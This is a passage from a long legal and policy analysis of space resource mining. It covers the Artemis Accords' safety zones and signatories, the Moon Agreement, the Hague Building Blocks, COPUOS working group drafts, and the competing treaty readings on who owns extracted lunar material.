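The first four of Section 11's eleven paragraphs mostly restate existing commitments. The signatories will act with due regard to other states, as Article IX requires, and give due consideration to the guidelines on long-term sustainability that COPUOS adopted in 2019. They may request consultations if they fear harmful interference, and will try to avoid intentionally causing it. The fifth paragraph commits them to tell each other where they are working and what they are doing if one of them has reason to expect interference or danger. The sixth leaves the definitions of harmful interference and safety zones to further multilateral work.

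The seventh paragraph nevertheless gives a working definition of a safety zone as the area in which a mission's normal operations, or an accident, could reasonably cause harmful interference. The zone's size should reflect the operation and its surroundings and be based on accepted science and engineering. The state running the mission should adjust the zone as the work changes, end it when the work stops, and promptly notify the other signatories and the UN Secretary-General each time.

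The last four paragraphs cover conduct around a zone:

- A state that maintains a zone must explain the basis for it if another signatory asks.
- It should publish information about the zone, but may protect trade secrets and data under export control.
- Other signatories "commit to respect reasonable safety zones" by giving notice and coordinating before they operate inside one.
- All of them must respect free access to every area of a celestial body, and should use zones in ways that encourage science and efficient mining.

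Suppose NASA hires the company to mine ice near the lunar south pole. A lander's exhaust can blow dust and rocks over a large area. In 2011 NASA recommended a two-kilometre radius to protect historic American equipment on the Moon, and a zone that size around the drill would cover about 12.5 square kilometres. The United States would have no formal veto over a Canadian lander coming down inside the zone, but Canada would first have to notify the United States and coordinate with it.

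A safety zone also strengthens the duty to consult in Article IX. Once an operator has announced one, a newcomer can hardly argue that it had no reason to expect interference, so some of the burden shifts to the newcomer. A zone lasts only as long as the operation, but a mine could run for decades, and the best deposits may be small. Coordinating with the same operator for twenty years might feel much like exclusion. The safeguard is the word "reasonable", but the signatories have named nobody to decide what is reasonable. By comparison, the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea normally limits safety zones around offshore platforms to 500 metres.

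Deplano traces the idea of safety zones to the Hague International Space Resources Governance Working Group rather than to NASA. The group, made up of academics, officials, companies and civil society groups, had recommended such zones around mining sites. She also cites a 1993 Russian space law that lets Russia set rules in the immediate vicinity of its space objects, binding both Russian and foreign organisations. She considers Section 11 clearer and more specific than Section 10, and sees it as emerging subsequent practice. She regards it as a supplementary aid to reading the treaty, since several parties openly resist the Accords.

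### Growth from 8 to 78 signatories

The founding eight became nine within a month, when Ukraine signed. Growth has since been uneven:

| Year | New signatories | Total at year's end |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 9 | 9 |
| 2021 | 5 | 14 |
| 2022 | 9 | 23 |
| 2023 | 10 | 33 |
| 2024 | 19 | 52 |
| 2025 | 7 | 59 |
| 2026, to 28 October | 19 | 78 |

The Artemis Accords had 61 signatories in early April 2026. Latvia signed on 20 April, and Uzbekistan became the 77th signatory on 19 October. Vietnam signed nine days later (Shaw, 2026, *NASA Welcomes Vietnam as Newest Artemis Accords Signatory*). About 40 per cent of the UN's members have now signed, including India, Brazil, Nigeria and most of Europe, but China and Russia have not.

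The spurt of signings in 2026 coincided with progress in the Artemis programme. Artemis II flew early in the year, and in March NASA presented plans for a Moon base and gave signatories more ways to take part. The timing suggests that the prospect of real missions encouraged countries to sign, although several of the new signatories have little to contribute to a mission.

### Why countries joined

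Governments rarely explain a signature in detail, so their motives have to be inferred from official statements and timing. Access to missions is the motive they mention most openly. NASA's administrator, Jared Isaacman, promised every signatory the opportunity to play "a meaningful role" in building a base on the Moon, as NASA (2026) reported after a meeting in Lima. At the same event, Peru's vice-minister of foreign affairs said that the country had joined to take part in a dialogue on space exploration and to form ties that would help its scientific development. Andina's *NASA promotes new cooperation initiatives among Artemis Accords signatories* (2026) reports that NASA has offered to fly interested countries' cubesats (very small satellites) on Artemis missions, and that Peru's space agency expects to join scientific projects from 2027.

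NASA's offer isn't always limited to Accords signatories. *Space Exploration Non Paper* (2026), an informal document that directs interested governments to NASA, invited ideas for lunar payloads from Accords countries "and like-minded partners". Signing the Accords shows a government's interest but does not guarantee it a place on a mission.

Diplomacy with Washington explains much of the timing of signatures, because signing the Accords is a convenient way for a government to make a friendly announcement with the United States. India signed during its prime minister's state visit in June 2023, Nigeria and Rwanda at a US summit with African leaders, and Malaysia and the Philippines alongside a summit of South-East Asian countries. When Côte d'Ivoire signed in September 2026, NASA's deputy administrator, Matt Anderson, presented the signing as an extension of cooperation the two countries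 already had on Earth (Dooren 2026, *NASA Welcomes Côte d'Ivoire as Newest Artemis Accords Signatory*).

Joining the Accords also requires little. Signatories pay no fee, and most will never have to establish a safety zone. *Artemis Accords Reach Another Milestone with Portugal* (2026) notes that countries may sign without taking part in Artemis, having a space programme or planning to explore the Moon. Liechtenstein and San Marino are both signatories. Türkiye, the 71st signatory, has more at stake. It intends to send its own spacecraft to the Moon in early 2027, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Türkiye joins Artemis Accords, plans Moon mission for 2027*.

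These motives limit what the 78 signatures can prove about mining. A government that wanted a cubesat launch or a ceremony in Washington had to accept Section 10 with the rest of the Accords. It evidently found the clause tolerable, which matters because several delegations at COPUOS have objected to unilateral mining rules. But apart from the four with ownership laws, few of the 78 signatories have had a practical reason to think about space mining.

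### The charge that others could only accept

Dmitry Rogozin, then head of Russia's space agency, complained in 2020 that a key part of the Accords was "too US-centric". The German space lawyer Stephan Hobe accused the Americans of trying "to walk softly to legitimise their deviation from the Outer Space Treaty". Frans von der Dunk, another specialist in space law, called the Accords a political project to gather support for the American reading of the treaty. Deplano, who quotes all three, adds that China disapproved of the unilateral approach but said little, since US law prevented NASA from cooperating with Chinese agencies anyway.

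American officials have sometimes made remarks that support the critics' case. At a meeting of signatories in Sydney in September 2025, Sean Duffy, then NASA's acting administrator, credited President Trump with ensuring that "American values would lead the way", and said that the coalition was critical to beating China to the Moon. NASA (2025) included both remarks in its press release.

The signatories reply that they are building on the treaty and developing the details together. Enrico Palermo, head of the Australian Space Agency, told the Sydney meeting that the shared aim was peaceful, safe and sustainable exploration. His Emirati counterpart, Ahmad Belhoul Al Falasi, spoke of contributing to a global framework. Australia, the United Arab Emirates and NASA co-chaired that meeting. Poland, Canada, the Emirates and Peru have each hosted a workshop.

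Deplano offers some support for this defence. She finds that the Accords closely match the Hague group's recommendations, the Building Blocks, written by a much wider range of people. But the group also recommended a voluntary international fund for sharing benefits, a registry of priority rights and a list of ways to settle disputes. The Accords contain none of these, and the omissions suit the countries most likely to mine first.

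The critics are largely right about the text. The United States drafted it, seven partners had a limited opportunity to influence it, and the other seventy signed it as it stood. Anderson confirmed these terms in October 2026 when a journalist asked about China and Russia, saying they might be able to join if they one day agreed with the principles, but that NASA saw no sign of that at present (Haberler's *77. Uluslararası Uzay Kongresi'nde "Artemis Anlaşmaları" bilgilendirme toplantısı yapıldı* (2026)). The signatories' reply better describes what happens after signing, when members can help decide how to apply the text.

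### What the working meetings have produced

Signatories first met as a group in September 2022 and now hold monthly calls, a workshop each spring and a meeting of agency heads each autumn. "Signing the Accords is really just the beginning," the State Department's John Thompson said in April 2026, according to ISS Tracker's *Latvia joins the Artemis Accords*.

The signatories took their most concrete step in October 2023, when they agreed on an initial set of information to share about planned missions to the lunar surface, including the expected launch date, the general nature of the activities and the landing location. NASA (2024) explains that sharing this information should keep missions from accidentally interfering with each other. In May 2024, representatives of 24 of the 40 signatories met near Montreal to work through a hypothetical scenario and discuss non-interference, compatible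 equipment and scientific data.

Progress since then is harder to measure. Madhyamam's *Artemis Accords signatories strengthen global cooperation for sustainable space exploration* reports that the agency heads established guidelines on non-interference in 2024. Yet in Sydney a year later they were still discussing recommendations on non-interference, including openness about launch dates, activities and landing sites, the same three items as in 2023. Al Falasi acknowledged in 2025 that safety zones were not well defined, and that it was still unclear how large one should be and what counted as harmful interference.

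The Lima workshop of May 2026 was more practical. Representatives of 30 countries and the American delegation reviewed the planned lunar missions of all the signatories present. More than a dozen landings were expected over the following 18 months. If two of those missions head for the same area, the signatories will have to apply Section 11 to a real case for the first time.

NASA does not list resource ownership among the topics of any of these meetings. The signatories have focused on preventing collisions and interference, where they all gain from a common rule, and have not changed Section 10 since 2020.

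### The International Lunar Research Station

China and Russia lead a rival project, the International Lunar Research Station. Their space agencies agreed in March 2021 to build it, and they plan a base near the lunar south pole by about 2035. By late 2024 eleven other countries had joined: Azerbaijan, Belarus, Egypt, Kazakhstan, Nicaragua, Pakistan, Senegal, Serbia, South Africa, Thailand and Venezuela. Universities and research institutes can also take part.

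Three of these countries later signed the Accords too: Thailand in December 2024, Senegal in July 2025, and Serbia, the 69th signatory, in July 2026 (Low, 2026, *NASA Welcomes Serbia as Newest Artemis Accords Signatory*). Nothing in the Accords prevents a signatory from working with China, and smaller countries evidently see a benefit in keeping both options open.

Partners join the station, a construction and research programme, by agreeing to contribute equipment, experiments or expertise. China and Russia's 2021 guide for prospective partners lists the use of lunar resources among the station's aims but has no rule on who would own them. The two governments do not appear to have published a counterpart to Section 10 since. A country can therefore belong to both groups without contradicting itself on mining, and the Accords have no rival coalition text on the subject. China and Russia have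 taken their objections to COPUOS, where they have a say in the wording.

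## The UN route: the Moon Agreement and the current talks

COPUOS finished the Moon Agreement, a treaty on lunar resources, four decades before the Artemis Accords. The General Assembly adopted it in December 1979, and it entered into force in 1984. Neither the United States nor the Soviet Union, then the only countries to have landed anything on the Moon, ever joined. A COPUOS working group is now drafting non-binding principles on space resources and aims to finish them in 2027.

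### Article 11 of the Moon Agreement

The Moon Agreement deals with resources directly, mostly in Article 11. It applies to the Moon and every other celestial body in the solar system except the Earth. The first paragraph of Article 11 makes the Moon and its natural resources "the common heritage of mankind", an idea that developing countries were also pressing in talks on the deep seabed. The negotiators did not define the phrase separately, but wrote that it finds its expression in the agreement's provisions, particularly paragraph 5 of the same article.

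In paragraph 5 the parties promise to set up an international regime for mining "as such exploitation is about to become feasible". The regime should make mining orderly and safe, manage the resources rationally, widen the opportunities to use them and share the benefits equitably among the parties. Developing countries, and countries that have contributed to exploring the Moon, would receive special consideration. The negotiators did not settle the size of each party's share, which body would run the regime or who would decide that mining was about to become feasible. Under Article 18, one third of the parties may request a review conference. If a majority agrees to hold one, it must consider the regime. No such conference has met.

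Paragraph 3 bars every state, organisation, company and person from owning the surface, the subsurface or "natural resources in place". American officials argued at the time that the words "in place" let a company own material once it had extracted it, and that mining did not have to wait for the regime. Opponents of the agreement feared it would have to wait. Article 6 allows parties to collect samples and, during scientific investigations, to use minerals in quantities appropriate to support their missions. A research base could therefore melt ice for drinking water. A company selling ice to be made into fuel would get little help from Article 6 and would have to rely on the words "in place".

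### Why the main space powers stayed out

American diplomats helped write the agreement, but the United States never signed it. In 1980 the L5 Society, a group that promoted human settlements in space, campaigned against it along with aerospace companies, and senior senators urged the administration to hold off on signing. The opponents expected the future regime to resemble the authority then planned for the deep seabed, in which states without the technology would be the majority and could set terms for the few that had it. They also doubted that anyone would invest in a mine before knowing those terms.

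The Soviet Union objected to the idea of common heritage for much of the 1970s. It accepted the phrase once the agreement limited its meaning, but did not sign. China joined COPUOS only in 1980, after the text was finished. France and India signed but never ratified, and both have since signed the Artemis Accords. The promise to negotiate a regime later therefore bound only countries that had no prospect of mining soon.

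The Moon Agreement's low membership still weakens the case for applying its concepts to other states. In April 2026, Canada's delegate told the COPUOS Legal Subcommittee that common heritage gets its meaning from Article 11 of the agreement, so the concept is undefined and inapplicable for the many states that have not joined. The delegate distinguished it from "the province of all mankind" in the Outer Space Treaty, which Canada takes to mean that space and its resources are open for everyone to use. The United Nations' *Outer Space*, an automatic transcript of the meeting, records this exchange among more than twenty delegations.

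### Saudi Arabia's withdrawal and the states in both groups

Saudi Arabia signed the Artemis Accords in July 2022. Six months later it notified the UN that it was leaving the Moon Agreement, and the withdrawal took effect in January 2024, leaving 17 parties. The government gave no detailed public explanation, but the order of events suggests that it saw a conflict between the two texts or wanted to regulate mining as it chose. In April 2026 its delegate told the subcommittee that the kingdom had prepared draft space regulations for public consultation, including rules on exploiting space resources.

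Most of the other parties have signed the Accords without leaving the Moon Agreement. There are at least eleven such states: Armenia, Australia, Austria, Belgium, Chile, Mexico, the Netherlands, Peru, the Philippines, Türkiye and Uruguay. Austria's delegate described the Accords as complementary to the space treaties and promised that Austria's activities under them would fully comply with its international obligations. Australia's delegate mentioned the country's membership of both in consecutive sentences.

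A state can hold this position for now because the two texts cover slightly different things. The Moon Agreement bans ownership of resources in place, while Section 10 of the Accords concerns extraction and does not mention ownership. The Accords are also non-binding, so a state that found a conflict would have to follow the treaty. But the position will become harder to hold once mining starts, because exploitation would then plainly be feasible and Australia or the Netherlands would have a duty to the other parties to make a serious attempt to create the regime that the United States has avoided since 1980. The eleven states are enough to call a review conference under Article 18 on their own.

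### The Hague Building Blocks

The most developed attempt at a compromise came from outside the UN. The Hague International Space Resources Governance Working Group, whose secretariat was at Leiden University, met from 2016 and published its Building Blocks in November 2019. These are non-binding recommendations for a future international framework.

The group went further on ownership than the Accords did a year later. It recommended that operators be able to acquire rights over extracted material through national laws or agreements between states, and that states recognise rights granted by other states. A buyer in France could then rely on a title that a company had obtained in Luxembourg. The group also recommended that an operator who registered a site be able to obtain a priority right to search or mine there, limited in area and time. In return, states would share benefits through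 cooperation, training and access to data, but the group did not propose compulsory payments.

This bargain gives miners more certainty than the Accords do, and gives other countries much less money than supporters of common heritage had hoped. It has influential backers at COPUOS. In April 2026 the Netherlands, a party to the Moon Agreement, recommended the Building Blocks to the Legal Subcommittee as a useful starting point and asked for further work on priority rights, resource rights and registration.

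### The working group's mandate and timetable

COPUOS agreed on a mandate for its own working group in 2021 and on a five-year plan in 2022. According to UNOOSA's *Working Group on Legal Aspects of Space Resource Activities*, the group must collect information on mining, study the existing law and assess whether further international instruments would help. It must then develop "initial recommended principles" for COPUOS to approve by consensus, after which the General Assembly may adopt them. Finally, it must suggest further work, which may include rules on mining and on sharing benefits.

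The plan set aside 2023 and 2024 mainly for gathering views and holding an international conference. The group's leaders were to draft principles in 2026, and its members were to finalise them in 2027. But governments received the first draft on 14 March 2025, a year early. Steven Freeland, an Australian law professor, wrote it as vice-chair. He later became chair, with Ayman Ahmed of Egypt as his deputy, and they issued revised drafts in July, October and December 2025.

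At the April 2026 session, the group held four formal and four informal meetings and agreed to work through the text in order, beginning with the preamble. According to the United Nations transcript of his report, Freeland said that he and Ahmed would produce another update within about a week, then a consolidated draft in all six UN languages by early September. He said members could then meet up to six times before the next session, aiming to reach consensus by 2027.

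The group published the consolidated draft alongside its meeting on 24 September 2026. *Space Resources and the Anatomy of Consensus at COPUOS* (Ünüvar, 2026) reports that Freeland had selected, combined or removed alternatives that earlier drafts left side by side. Ünüvar, who advises an organisation with observer status at COPUOS, thinks the principles may become the foundations of international law on space resources. Governments can still revise any part of the new draft.

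### What had common understanding in 2025, and what did not

The 2025 drafts show most clearly where governments disagreed, because Freeland sorted the proposals into two parts. Part 1 of the United Nations' *Initial draft set of recommended principles for space resource activities* (2025) contains concepts on which there "appears to be, in general terms, a common understanding", and Part 2 contains proposals that lack one. The common understanding covers the concepts in the headings more than the exact wording, and even Part 1 has many square brackets, which negotiators put around words they have not agreed on.

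Freeland and Ahmed, in *Updated draft set of recommended principles for space resource activities*, kept this structure in July 2025. On the points most relevant to a mine, their draft divided as follows:

| Question | Part 1 | Part 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Freedom to mine | All states are free to conduct space resource activities, subject to the principles | Extraction does not inherently constitute national appropriation |
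| Ownership of extracted material | No provision | A bracketed topic for possible later work |
| Safety zones | No provision | States may set up temporary zones around a site |
| Notice | Inform the UN, the public and scientists when conducting activities | Inform them before starting |
| Consultation | Consult in good faith if a worried state asks | Consult states likely to suffer interference before starting |
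| Environment | Restore affected areas to their original condition, as far as practicable | Avoid depleting the resources at a site |
| Benefits | Activities are for the benefit of all humankind | Possible later rules and mechanisms for sharing |

The freedom to mine appears in Part 1 without brackets, and the definition of "space resource activities" in the same part includes extraction and exploitation. Most governments in the working group therefore seem to have accepted, at least provisionally, that mining is a permitted use of space. France's delegate argued for this reading of "use" in 1966, and the 2025 drafts put it into proposed UN principles.

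Part 1 also has some demanding provisions. States would give priority to scientific missions and to mining that supports them. Before a company could mine, its government would need a procedure for reviewing the whole project against the principles. Whether the review should include an environmental impact assessment was still in brackets. The duty to restore a mined area to its original condition could be expensive, although it applies only "to the greatest extent practicable", which gives operators considerable leeway.

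The text changed slowly between the March and July drafts. Delegates spent much of the May 2025 session on the preamble and the headings. They moved the definitions into a separate principle and added a bracketed statement that the principles create no legally binding rights or obligations. They also put "should" beside "shall" in the sentence that introduces the principles. The proposals in Part 2 did not change during the session.

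Members added competing ideas. One member proposed a principle under which states would consider creating an international body to ensure that miners complied with the law. Another proposed an alternative preamble that cites both the Hague Building Blocks and the Artemis Accords, and presents the principles as a way to give investors predictability. The working group had not yet discussed either proposal in detail.

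### The clause that echoes the Accords

Optional Principle 2(E) comes closest to addressing the question the Outer Space Treaty left open. Its core is almost identical to the sentence on extraction in Section 10 of the Accords. If COPUOS adopted the principle, a committee that includes Russia and China would have approved the coalition's reading of Article II.

One bracketed change would extend the clause from extraction to "utilization", bringing it closer to covering what a company does with ice after digging it up. The other would restrict the clause by making it subject to the draft's own ban on national appropriation, which would add to the circularity that Deplano criticised in the Accords.

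The disagreement behind the clause is whether removing a resource changes its legal status. At the April 2026 session, the American delegate said that Article II does not limit ownership of resources "that have been removed from their place" on or below the surface. Russia's delegate argued that space resources are an integral part of outer space, so all the rules for outer space apply to them. On this view, lunar soil remains subject to the ban on appropriation even after someone scoops it up. The Russian delegate also accused some countries of trying to legalise the appropriation of extracted minerals through national law. Iran's delegate said that the treaty's ban extends to private entities and individuals.

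China took a less direct position. It supported a statement by the Group of 77 and China, a bloc of developing countries, which expressed concern about national laws allowing exploitation for economic purposes. Speaking for itself, China said it had submitted new wording to balance the freedom to use resources with non-appropriation, and suggested a registration system for mining operations, which would make sense only if mining were going to happen.

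Not all signatories of the Accords share the US position either. Germany, which signed in 2023, told the subcommittee that Articles I and II establish outer space as a "global commons", the description that President Trump's 2020 order had rejected. It said that the treaty gave good grounds for limited use of resources for missions, but that broader mining raised important legal and policy questions. Chile, another signatory, worried that other states might treat safety zones as de facto exclusion.

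That autumn, the clause was still among the proposals on which there was no common understanding, according to *Input to the Working Group on Legal Aspects of Space Resource Activities* (2025), a response to the October draft from Space Renaissance International, an advocacy group with observer status.

### Why progress is slow

COPUOS takes every decision by consensus, so any one of its 110 members can block a sentence. Russia can keep out wording that approves extraction, and the United States can keep out compulsory benefit sharing. The rule protects small states as well as large ones, but delay puts governments that want to restrict national extraction licences at a disadvantage, because they need a new agreement to do so. While the talks continue, Luxembourg and Japan can go on granting licences under their own laws.

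The United States has also ruled out in advance the strongest possible result, a legally binding agreement. "We do not need further legally binding agreements", its delegate said in April 2026 about the fundamental issues in space, according to another United Nations transcript. The delegation was willing to discuss non-binding principles and guidance, and in the debate on resources it offered the Accords as a starting point. It said it was "counterproductive" to discuss sharing the benefits of resources that nobody had yet extracted on a large scale.

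Many developing countries want to discuss benefits now because once a few companies have invested in mines, their governments will have less reason to accept a sharing rule. The United States wants to wait for much the same reason. The Group of 77 and China suggested an international instrument on commercial activities, and Iran wanted the principles to lead eventually to a binding framework. Greece proposed looking at the regimes for the deep seabed, radio frequencies and Antarctica. Britain insisted that any transfer of technology be voluntary and asked to replace "shall" with "should" or "will" throughout the principles.

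Other disputes take up time that the Committee could spend on mining. In February 2026 the United States rejected the term "developing countries" in favour of "countries in special situations", and China and others resisted. *COPUOS at a turning point* (Martinez, 2026) reports that delegates were still looking for an alternative when the full Committee met in June. The UN had to cut that session from eight days to seven because contributions from members were late or missing. Speakers had three minutes on most agenda items, and much of the negotiation moved into informal meetings held only in English. Informal meetings are the usual way to save time, but the Group of 77 and China had asked for the talks on resources to take place in formal sessions with interpretation.

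Eighty-four countries attended the June session. They did not agree on a report, so the session also ended without an agreed agenda or schedule for COPUOS and its subcommittees in 2027, when the principles are due. The Committee left its chair, Italy, to seek agreement on both in time for the General Assembly's October session. Martinez of the Secure World Foundation, which promotes sustainable uses of space, observes that growth in the Committee's membership makes its decisions more legitimate but also tends to weaken them.

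The working group was partly protected from this failure because the Legal Subcommittee had already endorsed its report in April. The group published the consolidated draft and met in September as planned. But the principles will still have to go back to the same Committee for approval, and every member can object there.

### Replacement or endorsement

The talks are not on course to replace the national laws or the Accords. To do that, COPUOS would need a rule on who owns extracted material, or an international body with the power to license mining. In the July 2025 draft, ownership appeared only as a bracketed phrase in Part 2's list of subjects for possible later work. The same list included an international licensing mechanism.

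The drafts give considerable support to the national route. Under Principle 9, a government must authorise a company before it mines and supervise it continuously afterward. This applies an existing duty under Article VI of the Outer Space Treaty, but it also assumes that private mining will go ahead under national licences. Canada's delegate argued that national regulation is a way of complying with the treaty and that COPUOS could next offer guidance on what national laws should contain.

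Several governments are trying to keep that support from becoming approval of everything in the national laws. South Africa's delegate said that the working group's task "is not to validate unilateral national approaches", and that national legislation cannot settle questions still disputed in multilateral talks. Brazil, whose 2024 law covers mining without granting ownership, said it would not write detailed domestic rules until countries reached a broad international understanding.

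The most likely result is a non-binding text that accepts mining and national licensing, adds duties to inform and consult, and leaves out ownership. Whether members keep Principle 2(E) will determine how far the text also endorses the Accords. If they keep it, COPUOS will have adopted the coalition's reading of Article II on extraction. If they drop it, Luxembourg could still license the company's ice mine and recognise its title, and a government that disagreed would have no UN rule on ownership to cite.

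## How to judge whether a gap has been filled

No court has ruled on who owns material mined in space, and the Outer Space Treaty doesn't give any court the power to decide. Government lawyers, investors and forecasters therefore have to judge for themselves whether the national laws and the Artemis Accords have filled the gap. They can apply the tests an international court would use: the treaty's words and purpose, the legal effect of its silence, what the parties have done since they joined, and customary international law. They can also ask how far companies and governments already rely on an answer, because reliance makes an answer harder to reverse even though it doesn't make law by itself.

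A company that wants to sell lunar ice needs permission to dig, ownership of what it digs up, and respect for that ownership from governments other than the one that licensed it. A test of whether a gap has been filled can support one of these without supporting the others.

### The treaty's text and purpose

The standard rules for interpreting a treaty are in the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties. The Convention came after the Outer Space Treaty, and the United States has never ratified it, but international courts treat its rules of interpretation as customary law, so they apply here too.

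Under Article 31, a reader starts with the ordinary meaning of the words, read in good faith, in context and in light of the treaty's object and purpose. Article 32 allows the reader to consult the negotiating record, either to confirm that meaning or to find one if the words are ambiguous or lead to an absurd result. Aganaba, in *Deriving Meaning Through Treaty Interpretation*, asks what a lawyer should do when the negotiating record and the parties' later practice contradict each other. The Convention partly answers this by including later practice that establishes the parties' agreement in the main rule, Article 31, and treating the negotiating record as only a supplementary aid.

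Extracting minerals passes this test fairly easily, because it falls within the ordinary meaning of "use" and most delegations in 1966 seemed to accept it. Ownership of the extracted material is harder to judge, because the ban on appropriating a celestial body may or may not cover water taken from one of its craters.

The treaty's purpose doesn't settle who owns minerals after extraction, because its drafters wanted both to prevent a scramble for territory and to make space activity benefit every country. The negotiating record doesn't settle it either, since nobody raised the question in the exchanges on Article II.

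### The case for ownership

The American argument that a company may own resources it has removed starts from Article I, according to the United Nations' *Committee on the Peaceful Uses of Outer Space, Legal Subcommittee, 65th session*. Under this argument, if the Moon is free for use, states may remove resources from it, and the treaty shapes how mining is done but does not broadly forbid it.

Supporters can also point to the Moon Agreement, whose drafters wrote a separate ban on owning resources "in place". They would hardly have needed it if Article II already covered every resource, and even they did not ban ownership after extraction. Supporters can cite the high-seas analogy that Luxembourg's legislators used as well, in which a fishing crew owns its catch.

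The third argument is about conduct. The United States holds the 382 kilograms of rock and soil that Apollo astronauts brought home as government property. The Soviet Union gave lunar fragments to a private citizen, who could later sell them. China lends some of its samples to foreign laboratories. All three governments have treated the samples as their own, apparently without any formal protest that they were breaching Article II.

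Several scholars accept at least part of this reasoning. Deplano cites Jinyuan Su, who argued in 2017 that neither treaties nor customary law prohibits private companies from exploiting space resources as such. Deplano writes that scholars appear to accept the Accords' reading of extraction, although delegations at COPUOS often disagree.

### The case against ownership

Critics point out that Article II forbids appropriation "by means of use", a phrase that supporters tend to pass over. Its drafters evidently thought that a permitted activity could turn into a forbidden one. A company that melts the ice in a small crater leaves none for anyone else, and unlike a fish stock, the ice won't return on any useful timescale. Colombia and Argentina have both signed the Accords, but at the April 2026 session Colombia's delegate warned that mining could lead to de facto appropriation by those with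 the greatest capacity, and Argentina's wanted safeguards against the same outcome.

The critics' other main argument is that a single state cannot make a company the owner of what it mines in space. Under Article VI, a company's mining counts as a national activity that its government must authorise. If that government also passes a law making the company the owner, it is hard to call the result purely private. The government is also granting title to something it never owned, in a place where it has no jurisdiction. These critics hold that only the parties to the treaty together can create ownership, because Article I makes space the province of all of them.

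Steven Freeland, who now chairs the UN working group on space resources, shared some of these doubts. In a 2009 commentary that Deplano cites, he and Ram Jakhu questioned whether mining was lawful without a specific international framework. By 2017, after the United States passed its law, the Legal Subcommittee's report recorded the view that unilateral action to promote national commercial interests in space resources was "unacceptable".

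Supporters have a slightly better reading of the text, because the freedom to use resources is of little use to anyone except a government supplying its own base if a miner may extract water but never own it. But critics have a good answer to the argument from samples. Article I separately protects scientific investigation, so accepting a laboratory's right to keep a few kilograms of soil does not mean accepting a company's right to sell thousands of tonnes of ice.

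### Whether silence means permission

Supporters sometimes cite the *Lotus* case to try to avoid the textual dispute. In August 1926 the French steamer *Lotus* collided with a Turkish ship on the high seas, and eight Turkish nationals died. Turkey prosecuted the French officer of the watch when the *Lotus* reached Constantinople. France argued that Turkey needed a rule of international law permitting the prosecution. In 1927 the Permanent Court of International Justice, the forerunner of the International Court of Justice, disagreed, writing, "Restrictions upon the independence of States cannot therefore be presumed." The judges split six to six, and their president's casting vote decided the case for Turkey.

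Under the principle, states may do anything on the Moon that no rule forbids. If the Outer Space Treaty does not ban owning extracted ice, Luxembourg may allow a company to own it.

The *Lotus* argument only works if no rule forbids ownership, and critics think Article II does forbid it. At most, *Lotus* could settle the question if the article remained ambiguous after every other method of interpretation had failed. Judges have also become less comfortable with the principle. In 2010 the International Court of Justice found that Kosovo's declaration of independence had violated no rule of international law, and Judge Bruno Simma criticised his colleagues for treating the absence of a prohibition as permission.

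The principle also leaves other states free to refuse recognition. If Luxembourg may grant the company title to its ice because no rule forbids it, Brazil may decline to recognise that title for the same reason. A company with a Luxembourg licence could sell the ice to a buyer in Luxembourg with some confidence, but if it sued in Brazil, a judge could reject its title without breaching the *Lotus* principle.

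### Russia accepts extraction and rejects ownership

Russia gave its fullest account of the law in its *Submission on the Mandate and Purpose of the Working Group* (2023). In it, Russia accepts that the Outer Space Treaty "does not restrict the use of natural resources, including their extraction". On this reading, mining is a kind of use, as the United States also argues.

The two governments disagree about what happens next. Russia maintains that use cannot give a state, a company or an individual a right of ownership. It argues that a lunar mineral, unlike one mined on Earth, keeps its extraterrestrial origin after it is removed, and that no country's law can extend beyond its jurisdiction. But Russia also asked the working group to define the boundary between "use" and "appropriation by use" and to establish the legal status of mined resources. These requests suggest that Russia sees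 more room for negotiation than its statements on ownership imply.

Russia's view of ownership has hardly changed. In 2021 its delegation described space resources as an inseparable part of outer space (*Выступление делегации Российской Федерации по пункту 14*), and it repeated the point in April 2026. Its proposals for institutions have changed more. In 2023 it wanted the working group to consider an international body modelled on the International Telecommunication Union, which coordinates satellite frequencies and orbits, or on the International Seabed Authority. In 2026 it put more weight on agreeing definitions and setting up monitoring.

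In 2026, the Russian delegate also came close to admitting that the national route works while arguing against national laws. The delegate warned that if states changed their legislation first, they might find it difficult or even impossible to agree on international rules later.

Some Russian lawyers think the official position harms Russia. Vylegzhanin, Yuzbashyan and Suvorov (2025), in *The Legal Regime of Natural Resources of Celestial Bodies*, fault it for ignoring the distinction between resources in place and extracted minerals. They argue that if a Russian company lawfully mined an asteroid but could not own the material, it could not validly transfer it to a processing plant, deliver it to a customer or pledge it to a bank. They recommend a Russian law granting ownership, but only after states have clarified the international position.

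Vylegzhanin and Yuzbashyan work at a university that belongs to Russia's foreign ministry, so their proposal may interest officials. But it is not government policy, and Russia's 2026 statement gave no sign that the ministry had adopted it.

### China leaves ownership open

China has been more careful. In June 2021 it proposed a UN working group on the subject, according to its paper *The Establishment of a Working Group on Potential Legal Models* (2021). In its April 2024 submission to that group, China insisted that non-appropriation applies to mining and asked for principles to put the ban into operation. It also wanted standards for authorising companies and protection against exhausting a deposit. The submission did not address who would own material after extraction.

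China has practical reasons to keep mining lawful. The submission describes plans to look for water ice with the Chang'e-7 probe, test the use of lunar resources with Chang'e-8 around 2028 and use such resources at the International Lunar Research Station. China and Russia signed an agreement on the station in 2022, and it entered into force in July 2024. Vylegzhanin and colleagues report that it lists the use of lunar resources as an area of cooperation. Both governments have therefore committed themselves to using lunar resources but left the legal regime for later.

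China objects more clearly to the way the United States has proceeded. Exovera's *China's Position on International Space Law* reports that China has criticised the Accords as unilateral and exclusive, and opposes safety zones. When the International Institute of Space Law (IISL) described China's position, China had neither passed a law on space resources nor launched an initiative outside COPUOS to promote its reading of the treaties.

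China's position has moved modestly since 2024, when it stressed reaffirming the ban on appropriation. By April 2026 it was offering draft wording to balance that ban with the freedom to use resources. It did not adopt Russia's argument that removing resources can never create ownership, so it could accept an ownership rule later without openly reversing itself.

### What the parties have done since 1967

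Under Article 31 of the Vienna Convention, an interpreter must take account of practice in applying a treaty if that practice "establishes the agreement of the parties" on what the treaty means. The International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, explained this rule in its 2018 conclusions, which Deplano uses to assess the Accords. She looks first for conduct in which parties apply the treaty and take a position on its meaning, then for a common understanding that the parties know about and accept.

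The conduct can be informal. Deplano cites a 1992 arbitration over charges at Heathrow Airport, in which the tribunal counted a memorandum of understanding between Britain and the United States. The Accords can therefore count even though they are non-binding. Silence can also count if the circumstances call for a reaction. In 1962 the International Court of Justice held Thailand to a map that placed the temple of Preah Vihear in Cambodia, because Thailand had not objected to it for decades.

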